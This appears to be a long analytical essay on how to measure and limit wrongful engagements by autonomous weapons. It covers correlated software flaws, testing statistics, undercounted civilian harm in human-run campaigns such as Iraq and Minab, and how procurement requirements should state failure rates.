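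In weapons that use machine learning, the flaw often lies in the training or testing data. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. They add that varied training images may not be enough, because a model that developers test only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting until it does well there may do worse in the tropics. According to the American policy group ARI, the image recognition in Maven, the US target-recognition system, had learned mainly from pictures taken in the Middle East and was of little use when Americans tried to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion.

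Weather and sensors can cause shared errors too. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes two hypothetical cases, a camera trained in desert glare that misreads the reflection of headlights on a foggy morning and an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people. Fog can cover a whole district, so every camera-guided munition above it would have the same difficulty.

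An enemy can create a shared cause on purpose. Popular Science reports that researchers put tape on a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit sign and got a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85. Other cars with the same software would presumably have done the same. ARI describes a slower method, in which an enemy tampers with training images so that the finished software consistently mistakes certain civilian vehicles for military ones. Fog comes and goes by chance, so a planner can look up how often it occurs, but an enemy who has found a trick can save it until hundreds of weapons are in the air, and past records will not show how likely that is.

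### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose two fleets each make 10,000 decisions about non-targets in a campaign. In the steady fleet, each decision has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a wrongful engagement, as in the last section's campaign table. The all-or-nothing fleet has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying a flaw that raises its error rate to 1 in 100, and otherwise makes no errors.

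| | Steady fleet | All-or-nothing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful engagements per campaign | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | practically certain | 10 per cent |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 30 |
| Total exceeded in one campaign in twenty | 15 | 100 |

The fleets have the same average number of wrongful engagements. The all-or-nothing fleet looks ten times safer by the chance of at least one wrongful engagement, but that measure counts a campaign with one wrongful engagement the same as a campaign with a hundred. Only the standard deviation and the bad-case total in the last row show that fleet's risk of many wrongful engagements in one campaign.

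A bad-case total can miss a rare shared flaw. The total exceeded in one campaign in five is 12 for the steady fleet but zero for the all-or-nothing fleet, because its flaw appears in only one campaign in ten. Similarly, the total exceeded in one campaign in twenty would miss a flaw with a 2 per cent chance of appearing. It is safer to state the chance of exceeding some intolerable total. The chance of more than 50 wrongful engagements is 10 per cent in the all-or-nothing fleet and practically zero in the steady one.

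A commander who cares only about the average number of victims has no reason to prefer either fleet. But a hundred wrongful attacks in one campaign may do more than ten times the damage of ten, for instance if they lead allies to withdraw or an enemy to escalate. If so, the steady fleet is better, although it wrongly harms someone in almost every campaign.

### Correlation and the spread of totals

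Statisticians describe such dependence with a correlation, *r*, between the errors in any two decisions. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each decision has a chance *p* of error and one has gone wrong, the chance that another has also gone wrong is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.001 and *r* is 0.01, that chance is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the usual chance.

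For *N* decisions, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

Each decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*) by itself, which gives the part outside the brackets. Every decision also pairs with the *N* − 1 others, and each pairing adds *rp*(1 − *p*). With 10,000 decisions there are nearly 100 million such pairings, so even a weak correlation outweighs the decisions' individual contributions.

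If *p* is 0.001 and *r* is zero, the variance is 9.99 and the standard deviation about 3. If *r* is 0.01, the variance is about 1,009 and the standard deviation about 32. Even an *r* of 0.001, which a tester would struggle to distinguish from zero, raises the standard deviation to about 10, as large as the average. The all-or-nothing fleet has an *r* of about 0.009.

The all-or-nothing fleet produces totals of zero or near 100, and almost never a total near its average of 10. The standard deviation of 32 shows that the average is a poor forecast, but it doesn't describe a range of ordinary results, since a total can't be less than zero. The analyst still needs the bad-case total to judge how poor the forecast is.

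A larger campaign averages out independent errors, but not a flaw that all its decisions share. If errors are independent, a campaign of a million decisions has an expected total of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32, or 3 per cent of the expected total. With an *r* of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160, more than three times the expected total.

The formula also assumes that every pair of decisions is equally correlated. This suits a software flaw, which can affect every decision, but not fog that affects only one morning's decisions. Suppose the 10,000 decisions fall on 100 days, 100 to a day, and only errors on the same day are correlated. Each decision is then correlated with 99 others instead of 9,999, and at the same *r* the standard deviation is only about 4.5. An analyst therefore needs to know how many decisions one cause can affect as well as how strongly it affects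 them.

### Munitions that pass the same objects

Errors can be correlated even if no weapon has a defect, because some objects are harder to recognize than others. Jacques illustrates this with an invented example in which 60 per cent of the non-targets in an area are of a kind that the munition attacks 5 per cent of the time, 10 per cent are of a kind it attacks 10 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent are of a kind it attacks 20 per cent of the time. Overall, it attacks 10 per cent of the non-targets.

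If one munition has wrongly declared an object a target, the object is probably one of the harder kinds, so the chance that another munition will make the same error rises to 14.5 per cent. If the first munition correctly passed over the object, the chance falls to 9.5 per cent. These figures correspond to an *r* of 0.05.

Correlated errors weaken the safeguard of having a second munition confirm each target. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and an *r* of 0.05, both munitions would wrongly declare the same object a target about once in 20,000 encounters. If their errors were independent, this would happen once in a million. Confirmation would still cut the error rate twentyfold, but a force that had assumed independence would make about 50 times as many wrongful attacks as it had calculated.

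Flying the same route creates a further dependence between munitions. Jacques compared two munitions searching for one target along the same path with two searching along opposing paths. He calculated that the chance of success was lowest on the same path and highest on opposing paths. In simulations with highly lethal warheads, the chance was 72 per cent on the same path and 76 per cent on opposing paths at a false target attack rate of 0.005 per square kilometre. At a rate of 0.05, it was 20 per cent and 26 per cent. The simulated munitions judged each object independently, so the difference came from the route. If the target lies near the end of a shared path, both munitions must pass every non-target before it, and either may destroy itself on one of them. On opposing paths, one munition starts near the target.

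Jacques recommends flying munitions on offset tracks or approaching from different directions, which also partly reduces the correlation between their errors at each object. This would help little with a gap in the training data, because software that has never learned to recognize a bus would have trouble recognizing one from any side.

### What correlated trials are worth

Correlation also reduces what a test can reveal. An error rate measured in *n* independent trials has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the trials are correlated, the variance is larger by the factor in brackets above, so they carry as much information as a smaller number of independent trials:

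effective number of trials = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With 3,000 trials and a correlation *r* of 0.01 between errors, the effective number of independent trials is 3,000/(1 + 2,999 × 0.01), or about 97. By the rule of three, 97 independent trials without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3 per cent, roughly thirty times the limit from 3,000 such trials. This limit is approximate because the formula for the effective number matches the spread of the results, but not exactly the chance of seeing no errors.

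Adding more trials of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number of independent trials can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 100 here. Even the 584,000 error-free trials needed for a rate of 1 in 195,000 in the last section would count as only 100 independent trials.

Testers can recover most of the lost information by varying the conditions. Suppose one day in ten is foggy, regardless of the weather the day before, and the weapon attacks 1 non-target in 100 in fog and none in clear weather. Its average error rate is 1 in 1,000, and errors on the same day have an *r* of about 0.009, rounded to 0.01 in the middle column of the table.

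| How testers spread 3,000 trials | Equivalent independent trials | Chance of finding no error |
|---|---|---|
| All on one day | 97 | 90 per cent |
| 100 a day for 30 days | 1,508 | 14 per cent |
| 10 a day for 300 days | 2,752 | 6 per cent |

Testers who ran all their trials on a single day would most likely have clear weather and report no errors. If they spread the same number of trials over 300 days, the results would be nearly as informative as those of 3,000 independent trials, which would have a 5 per cent chance of showing no errors.

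Varying the conditions helps only with conditions that testers thought to vary. Three hundred days in a desert would not include a European winter. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the report behind the Popular Science article, called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" when UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, released it. "Unforeseeable" is too strong for fog or snow, which any tester can foresee, but it fits the date line.

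Testing also tends to miss the worst kind of flaw, the kind that test conditions do not trigger. If a flaw caused 1 error in 100 decisions under all conditions, 300 trials would reveal it about 95 per cent of the time, and developers would presumably correct it. A weapon that has passed a long test is therefore less likely to have a flaw than one that has not, but any serious flaw that remains will probably appear suddenly, in new conditions and in many weapons at once.

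### Harm before people intervene

Scharre argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on its damage potential, meaning how much damage it can do between when it starts to fail and when people correct it. Damage potential grows with the power of the warhead, the speed of engagements, the ammunition carried, the area the weapon can reach and the time people take to step in. Since identical weapons are likely to share a software flaw, he wants militaries to add up the damage potential of every weapon of the type in use. An autonomous weapon could therefore be more dangerous than one that people control, even if it failed less often.

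He illustrates the argument with four radar-hunting weapons that could use the same seeker and so make the same mistake. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. If it hits something else, the crew can stop firing. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall any that are already in the air. A hypothetical reusable drone that needed a person's approval for each shot would risk one missile at a time, but a fully autonomous version could fire all its missiles at the wrong targets.

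If 40 Harpys were beyond recall when a flaw appeared, they could make at most 40 wrongful attacks, while 40 fully autonomous drones with four missiles each could make 160. A force can limit this maximum without knowing the error rate, by restricting how many weapons are beyond recall at once.

For a flaw that continues over several days, a simple model multiplies three numbers:

wrongful engagements = engagements per day × wrongful share × days to detection.

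At 1,000 engagements a day, a fault that makes 1 per cent of them wrongful and takes three days to detect produces 30 wrongful engagements. If people noticed the fault and stopped the weapons by the end of the first day, there would be 10, and if they took a month there would be 300. Halving the delay reduces the total as much as halving the error rate, and may be easier.

The delay depends on how often somebody recognizes a wrongful engagement as one. If each has a 5 per cent chance of coming to light, the first report will come after an average of 20, however fast the campaign moves. At ten a day that takes two days, and if commanders need another day to halt the weapons, the total is again 30. At 100 a day, the first report would arrive after about five hours, but another 100 wrongful engagements would follow during the day commanders needed to react, so most of the total of 120 would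 come after the first warning.

A reporting rate of five per cent may be optimistic for weapons that send nothing back, such as the quadcopters tested near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Popular Science points out that, until after the shooting, soldiers have no reason to suspect an error that never appeared in testing. A single report may look like an ordinary mistake. If the weapons normally make one wrongful engagement a day, the force will receive a report about every twenty days, and it may take two or three reports close together before anybody suspects a flaw.

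Scharre's main evidence is the Patriot record of 2003. He dates the Tornado shoot-down to 24 March and the F/A-18 shoot-down to 2 April, and he thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. The misclassification and faulty identification signal that led to the Tornado's loss would probably have recurred given enough encounters, whereas the F/A-18 was lost through a rare combination of circumstances. The argument is plausible, but it can't be checked because nobody ran the batteries without crews.

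A person who approves each attack can stop a shared error only by judging independently of the software, which takes time. ARI reports that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds. Citing research on attention, it says people need roughly three seconds for even a basic grasp of a situation and benefit from more time up to about seven. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for defences against fast attacks. ARI describes this as a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee. Crews who have learned to trust the software will approve its mistakes even when they have five seconds to decide.

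### Finding a flaw once and fixing it everywhere

Shared flaws have one advantage over the mistakes of individual people, which is that engineers who find a flaw can remove it from every weapon, while a lesson one tired pilot learns does not automatically pass to other pilots. For example, according to ARI, new satellite images of Ukraine were added to Maven's training data once its weakness there was clear. Scharre also notes that the Army has since corrected the problems behind the Patriot shoot-downs, both in the system and in its operators' training.

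Collecting reports from a whole fleet makes such corrections easier. American regulators require companies that run self-driving cars on public roads to report crashes that happen while some form of autonomy is engaged. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes an analysis of these reports from San Francisco that sorted the crashes into four general types, including missed detections. A military could sort wrongful engagements in the same way, but those behind enemy lines may never be reported, whereas police can find a crashed car in the street.

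People don't always fix the flaws they find. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the known weakness in Patriot's identification system had never been robustly fixed. Corrections can also fail. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. On 2 April, an officer responded to an apparent missile by ordering the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, and the system fired automatically. The standby rule addressed one route to a mistaken launch but left another open. A software update carries a similar risk because it may introduce a new flaw into every weapon.

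The difference Scharre draws between autonomous weapons and people is also one of degree. He argues that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. That is right for misjudgements each person makes alone, but people who work from the same faulty intelligence, or who have all learned to trust the same screen, can err together. An Army investigation criticized the whole Patriot community, not one crew, for "trusting the system without question".

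A force can limit the reach of a flaw by using more than one kind of software. Suppose the all-or-nothing fleet ran two programs, each making half the decisions and each with its own independent one in ten chance of a flaw. The average would still be 10 wrongful engagements. The chance of a harmful campaign would rise from 10 to 19 per cent, but a harmful campaign would usually involve about 50 wrongful engagements, and the chance of about 100 would fall from 10 to 1 per cent. The two programs would have to be separate enough not to share flaws. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that many military systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, so two manufacturers could build on the same model and inherit the same weakness.

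Whether the ability to fix flaws outweighs the danger of sharing them depends on how often new flaws appear and how long each lasts. Suppose people directing 1,000 engagements a day would make five wrongful ones. Autonomous weapons would make one, plus a total of 30 more each time a new flaw appeared and went unnoticed for three days. Without a new flaw, the weapons would make four fewer wrongful engagements a day than people, so they would do better on average if new flaws appeared less often than once every seven and a half days. If each flaw lasted a month and caused 300 extra wrongful engagements, new flaws would have to appear less often than once every 75 days. They could appear more often than that if an enemy were looking for them or the army moved to new ground every season.

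## Error rates in campaigns run by people

The comparison at the end of the last section assumed that five of every 1,000 engagements by people are wrongful. Published records of human campaigns rarely give such a rate, because the people who keep them count other things. Anyone claiming that an autonomous weapon errs less often than people needs a rate for each, in the same unit and with the same definition of failure.

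### What the records count

Most data on human error are reported per strike. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a CNA study, defines the rate of civilian harm as the share of strikes that harm civilians. CNA's analysts tracked this rate every month for the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. When it rose for several types of operation in January 2011, they alerted the headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the rate fell.

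Calculating an error rate per target decision would require the number of objects that people examined and spared, which strike logs leave out. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, American forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys in the first half of 2005, when they fired on people who seemed threatening. Converting that total into a rate per decision would also require the number of vehicles that soldiers let past. Rates per hour are just as scarce. Human analysts scored 84 per cent against Maven's 60, but their score was only a hit rate.

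Friendly-fire figures often use casualties as the denominator. CNA reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 17 per cent. If the Iraqi army had caused half as many American casualties, the share would have been 30 per cent, although the Americans would have made the same mistakes.

Human rates also vary widely. CNA found that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, although people made the decisions in both cases and drones had high-resolution cameras. CNA attributed the difference to a complex chain of command, poor information sharing and crews' misplaced confidence in the aircraft. If an autonomous weapon had five times the rate of crewed aircraft, its developer could truthfully advertise it as twice as safe as drones flown by people.

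The human error rate also changes over time. After commanders in Afghanistan tightened their guidance in 2009, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year.

### The ground survey in Iraq

Official rates depend on how many deaths officials learn about. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested one such rate by visiting places that the American-led coalition had bombed in its war against the Islamic State. Common Dreams (2017) reports that they went to nearly 150 sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, and to the American base in Qatar where officers directed the strikes. They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, a rate based on 103 strikes in one sample area, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

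Democracy Now! (2017) reports that the coalition's own data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate on the ground was 31 times the official rate.

Most of the difference probably comes from the numerator. An air force plans and logs its strikes, so it knows roughly how many it has carried out, but it often doesn't know whom they killed. Khan and Gopal explain in *The Uncounted* that the coalition opened an inquiry when it noticed an irregularity in a mission or received an allegation. If a strike killed a family and neither happened, it still added one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

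Investigators also checked allegations against the coalition's own logs, so a gap in the logs could lead them to reject a true allegation. An Air Force captain told Khan and Gopal that the military had the coordinates of every strike, but when they submitted coordinates of their own, they found that this was not always true (Khan and Gopal, 2018, *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings*).

The official rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of strikes killing civilians that officials acknowledge. If one in five strikes throughout Iraq killed civilians, about 2,800 strikes did so, and the coalition acknowledged about 3 per cent of them.

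That calculation probably overstates the undercount if more people lived near targets in the sample area than in the rest of Iraq. The sample is also small. If its 103 strikes were independent, a rate of one in five has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 13 to 29 per cent. But even if the national rate was only 5 per cent, the coalition would have recognized about one fatal strike in eight.

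According to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, the New York Times later obtained more than 1,300 internal Pentagon reports on civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and found hundreds of deaths that the reports left out.

This undercount can reverse a comparison with an autonomous weapon. Suppose 5 per cent of the weapon's strikes kill civilians, and its cameras reveal half of those cases. Its recorded rate is 2.5 per cent, four times the coalition's official rate, although its true rate of 5 per cent is a quarter of the coalition rate Khan and Gopal measured. If the weapon sent back no video, its recorded rate might be lower than both coalition rates. For a fair comparison, investigators would have to visit the sites of both kinds of strike and use the same method at each.

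### Wrong targets and bystanders

The one-in-five figure covers every strike that killed a civilian, whatever the crew was aiming at. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) recounts how the coalition bombed Basim Razzo's home in Mosul in September 2015, having mistaken it for an Islamic State headquarters, and killed four members of his family. That was a wrongful engagement. The survey would also have counted a strike on a real headquarters that killed four people next door, although the target would have been a proper one.

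Counts of deaths also miss some wrongful engagements. If a crew bombs an empty farmhouse by mistake, the strike does not enter a civilian casualty rate, but an autonomous weapon that attacked an empty tractor on a test range would fail the test. Comparing that test result with a human casualty rate would therefore be unfair to the weapon. Khan and Gopal's 20 per cent, however, includes bystanders, so comparing it with the weapon's share of wrongful engagements would be unfair to people.

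CNA analysts found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had come under insurgent attack every day for a week saw figures moving on a nearby ridge, one apparently with a weapon slung over the back. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the resulting attack killed one and wounded four.

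*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) quotes experts who found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, whereas CNA's 2018 figure refers to casualties. The two shares could differ considerably. If misidentification caused 50 of 100 incidents and harmed three people in each, while the other 50 incidents harmed one person each, it would account for 75 per cent of the casualties.

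An analyst could estimate misidentifications per strike by multiplying the share of harmful incidents that involved misidentification by the rate of harmful strikes. If the share is half, a rate of one harmful strike in five gives one misidentification in 10 strikes, and a rate of one in 157 gives one in 314. These estimates are rough illustrations, because they apply an Afghan share to Iraqi strikes and do not resolve the 31-fold disagreement about the rate.

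In CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, analysts sorted more than 2,000 incidents into twelve pathways to harm and judged that AI could at least partly mitigate all twelve. CNA does not estimate what share of these errors a machine could prevent.

The functions they propose are mostly warnings for human crews. To protect bystanders near proper targets, software could alert a crew when people walk into the target area, or when new cars appear beside a building after planners have estimated the risk to civilians. To prevent attacks on the wrong object, it could warn a crew that it had lost its vehicle and was now tracking another, or that a red cross was visible. Recognizing a red cross may be difficult, because protective emblems appear to be missing from the images militaries use to train their models, according to Just Security.

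Suppose 20 of 1,000 human strikes kill civilians, and ten of those strikes do so because of misidentification. Software that halved the misidentifications and changed nothing else would reduce the total to 15, a fall of 25 per cent. Software that eliminated misidentification would still leave ten, and to do so it would have to correct intelligence errors made long before any camera saw the target.

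### The school in Minab

A mistake of that kind appears to have led to the American attack on the primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the building. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), cites a reported 175. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report of their investigation until after the November elections at the earliest, so the public account rests mainly on what officials told Bloomberg.

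The Iranian school that was struck stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed a wall between the two by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

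Before the 2026 attack, Maven helped staff cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

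The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI chose the school by itself, and Admiral Cooper said that people retained the final authority. The strike therefore doesn't belong in a column for autonomous weapons. It also fits poorly in a column for people, because the software's speed and the staff's trust in it contributed to the error. The more AI-assisted mistakes an analyst attributes to people, the easier it is for a fully autonomous weapon to beat the human rate.

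The strike also does not show how well software recognizes schools. Vals's models marked this school in satellite pictures, but the wrong label in the actual attack came from a database. An autonomous weapon ordered to destroy the building at those coordinates would probably have hit it too.

The problem predates machine learning. Crootof writes that in 1988 the USS Vincennes's combat system marked an Iranian passenger plane with a fighter jet icon, and the crew shot it down despite contradictory data, killing 290 people.

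A separate column for strikes that people approved with the help of AI would avoid the misclassification, but it would need its own denominator. CENTCOM's total of 13,000 targets does not show how many Maven helped to prepare.

The incidents in the numerator also need to be sorted by type. The letter from members of Congress lists two incidents besides Minab. In Kuhestak, on 1 September, an American weapon reportedly missed a communications complex, and an explosion at a wedding nearby killed five people. If that account is right, the weapon failed to reach the target its crew had chosen, so the deaths should be counted under malfunctions. In Lamerd, 21 people died at a sports hall, and the Pentagon denies responsibility. Only Minab is clearly a wrongful engagement, although all three incidents would count in a casualty rate if investigators confirmed them.

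Crootof blames the Pentagon's targeting process for Minab, including its decision to dismantle programmes for reducing civilian harm. According to the letter, Central Command's staff for this work reportedly fell from more than ten people to one. Such cuts could raise the human error rate and make autonomous weapons look better by comparison, even if their software did not improve.

### A lower rate and more attacks

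CNA recommended in 2018 that states compare rates of inadvertent engagements by autonomous and other weapons. It argued that if autonomous weapons had a lower rate, the legal duty to take feasible precautions might require states to use them. It cited the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who see no moral dilemma in using such weapons if they pose less risk to civilians than human soldiers do.

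"Less risk" could mean less risk per attack or less risk to the people who live where the attacks happen. A lower error rate can come with more wrongful engagements if the number of engagements grows enough. If people carry out 1,000 engagements in a district with an error rate of 2 per cent, 20 engagements are wrongful. Cheap autonomous weapons that halved the rate but carried out 10,000 engagements would make 100 wrongful ones.

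Defenders of the weapons can reply that people would have carried out some of those 10,000 engagements anyway, perhaps with worse weapons and a higher error rate. The table compares the 100 wrongful engagements that the force made with autonomous weapons to the number it would have made without them.

| Engagements that people would have made anyway | If 2 per cent were wrongful | If 5 per cent were wrongful |
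|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 500 |

If autonomous weapons err in 1 per cent of engagements and people err in 2 per cent, the weapons reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of their engagements replace human ones. If people err in 5 per cent, more than a fifth is enough. In general, the share of the weapons' engagements that replace human ones must exceed the weapons' error rate divided by the human error rate.

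Faster targeting probably leads to additional engagements as well as replacing slower ones. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that in 2015 planners of the campaign in Syria could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target, partly because some targets required certainty of no collateral damage. Palantir sells software that prompts operators to check for schools, hospitals and housing nearby. If the software makes those checks faster and better, the force will make fewer errors per target but will also attack targets that the old delays would have spared.

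The claim about worse weapons has some historical support. In the newsletter essay *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, benvanroo argues that civilian harm from American air campaigns declined over half a century as bombs became more precise, but concedes that the decline was uneven and that the comparison does not control for other variables. But Lewis and Ilachinski note that a precise bomb does not protect civilians whom the crew has misidentified as a target. Replacing artillery with small drones may therefore save many bystanders without reducing wrongful engagements.

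The case for autonomous weapons is strongest where people would otherwise have shelled a map reference without seeing what was there, because a drone that examines the target before attacking has a chance to detect that it is a bus. Where the alternative is a pilot watching the same street through a good camera, the argument that people would use a cruder warhead is irrelevant, and defenders of the autonomous weapon would need evidence that it identifies targets better than the pilot does.

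## Which unit a requirement should use

An army that wants proof that an autonomous weapon identifies targets better than a pilot must state how often the weapon may fail, and in what unit. The 2023 edition of the US directive on autonomy in weapons sets no numerical rate, and neither do the provisions Sari quotes from the UN experts' draft text of 5 June 2026. The draft instead calls for human judgement and control at a level that suits the circumstances, a phrase that several delegations described as too vague.

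Governments may still add a numerical requirement. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), they agreed in Geneva in November to give the experts two years to develop an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding.

### Limiting the wrongful share

Lawyers assess attacks one at a time. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object, not to a category. He cites the Dragomir Milošević appeal judgment, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful. For a single attack, the relevant number is the chance that the object is not a proper target, given that the weapon has decided to attack it. The wrongful share is the average of that chance over all the weapon's attacks, so on this argument a requirement should limit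 the wrongful share.

A weapon can meet a limit on its average rate of wrongful attacks and still fail often in one kind of place. Suppose it makes 980 attacks on open ground, where 0.1 per cent are wrongful, and 20 in villages, where 45 per cent are. About ten of the 1,000 attacks are wrongful, so the weapon meets a limit of 1 per cent. A buyer can apply the limit separately to each kind of ground, which helps, but 20 attacks are too few to estimate the rate in villages with any precision.

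The law doesn't supply the limit either. Under Britain's military manual, a person or object gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would gain and how much harm a mistake would do. He is probably right about individual attacks, but a purchasing requirement governs which weapons an army buys. An army can refuse to buy any weapon with a wrongful share above 5 per cent, and its lawyers can still forbid an attack beside a hospital when the doubt is only 2 per cent.

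Deciding what counts as one attack is a harder problem. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats each engagement by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when somebody activates the weapon. On this view, the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. Other lawyers date the attack from the moment the weapon selects an object or releases force. Jonathan Kwik, whom Sari cites, argues that if every shot is a separate attack, the law essentially rules out autonomous weapons.

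The choice of unit can change a failure rate greatly. The CBU-105, described in Robert Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), is an air-dropped weapon that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small warheads over an area of roughly 460 by 150 metres, and each can pick out its own armoured vehicle. The Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of targets. Suppose all 40 warheads found something to attack, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of choosing wrongly. The failure rate would be 1 per cent per engagement, but 33 per cent per release if a release counted as a failure whenever it included at least one wrongful engagement.

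A requirement can avoid this dispute by stating the failure rate per object attacked and the largest number of engagements that one launch can produce. For the CBU-105, these would be 1 per cent and 40 engagements. Lawyers could still disagree about when the attack began, but the answer would not change the number of buses wrecked.

### Limiting the total

A requirement that limits only the rate of wrongful engagements lets their total number grow with every extra sortie. The people who live under a campaign suffer that total, and a family whose bus is wrongly attacked gains nothing from the thousands of buses the weapon correctly passed over. On this argument, a requirement must also cap exposure or the total itself to guarantee those people any limit on the harm.

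American officials seem to have reasoned this way about LOCAAS, the cancelled search munition. Work writes that the Pentagon never fielded it, despite successful tests, because leaders worried that the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened. He says it could search up to 62 square miles, about 160 square kilometres. At the rate used in earlier examples, 0.005 false declarations per square kilometre, a munition that searched that whole area and met no real targets would have a 55 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack, compared with 22 per cent over 50 square kilometres. LOCAAS could also search more ground when it was launched closer to its targets, because it had more fuel left, so its rate per sortie would have depended on the launch distance.

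The objection to limiting the total is that a buyer cannot know how long a war will last or how fast it will go. Opinio Juris notes that US forces made more strikes in 100 hours in Iran than in the first six months against the Islamic State. A planner who relied on the earlier campaign would have underestimated the pace more than fortyfold. A base's defensive guns could also reach the limit on wrongful engagements while missiles are still arriving. No commander would switch them off then, and perhaps none should.

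The buyer and the commander can divide the work. The buyer limits the rate, which depends mostly on the weapon and can go into a contract. The commander receives a fixed allowance of hours or area and must ask for more when it runs out. Nobody has to predict the length of the war, because each renewal covers a known amount of exposure. Part of this arrangement is already American practice. Work says that the US military has restricted autonomous weapons to particular classes of target and limited the size of their search areas and the length of their searches. Commanders under pressure might renew the allowance every time. Even then, each renewal would leave a signed record of the expected number of wrongful engagements, which an open-ended authorization does not provide.

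### Limiting what testers can measure

A requirement has little force if nobody can check it before the purchase. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon's wrongful share is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 independent engagements without a wrongful one. With a munition like LOCAAS, that means destroying 300 munitions, and the result would apply only to the mixture of targets and non-targets on the test range. An aircraft carrying the munition's seeker can cover 1,200 non-targets in an hour without destroying any munitions. On this view, requirements should limit errors per non-target or per square kilometre, because testers can afford to measure those rates.

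An error rate per non-target is a poor measure of harm without the encounter density. The example munition made 4,000 times as many errors an hour over a town as over a desert, but its rate per non-target was the same in both places, so a requirement stated in that unit would treat them alike.

The buyer can state an object density along with the rate, as the Air Force did for LOCAAS when it specified clutter for three regions. Vehicles are easier to count than recognition errors, and a force can update the count from recent images before each operation. But the rate and the density must cover the same objects. Suppose each square kilometre holds five vehicles and 50 boulders, and the weapon attacks one vehicle in 1,000 and no boulders. A tester who counts everything reports one error in 11,000 objects. If a planner multiplies that rate by the number of vehicles alone, the forecast will be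 too low by a factor of 11.

A rate per square kilometre avoids that mistake, but neither measure shows how the weapon will perform with a hurried crew or a wrong target profile. An engagement record would reflect those conditions. Both rates are cheap to measure partly because they leave such conditions out.

### Ways to flatter each rate

Each unit also gives a developer a way to improve the figure without protecting anybody. In an invented example, a reusable drone flies 100 four-hour sorties and meets 10,000 non-targets and 100 targets. It attacks ten of the non-targets and 90 of the targets. The drone still makes ten wrongful engagements in every row of the table.

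| What the developer changes | Unit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also counts 90,000 boulders and sheds | Non-target met | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
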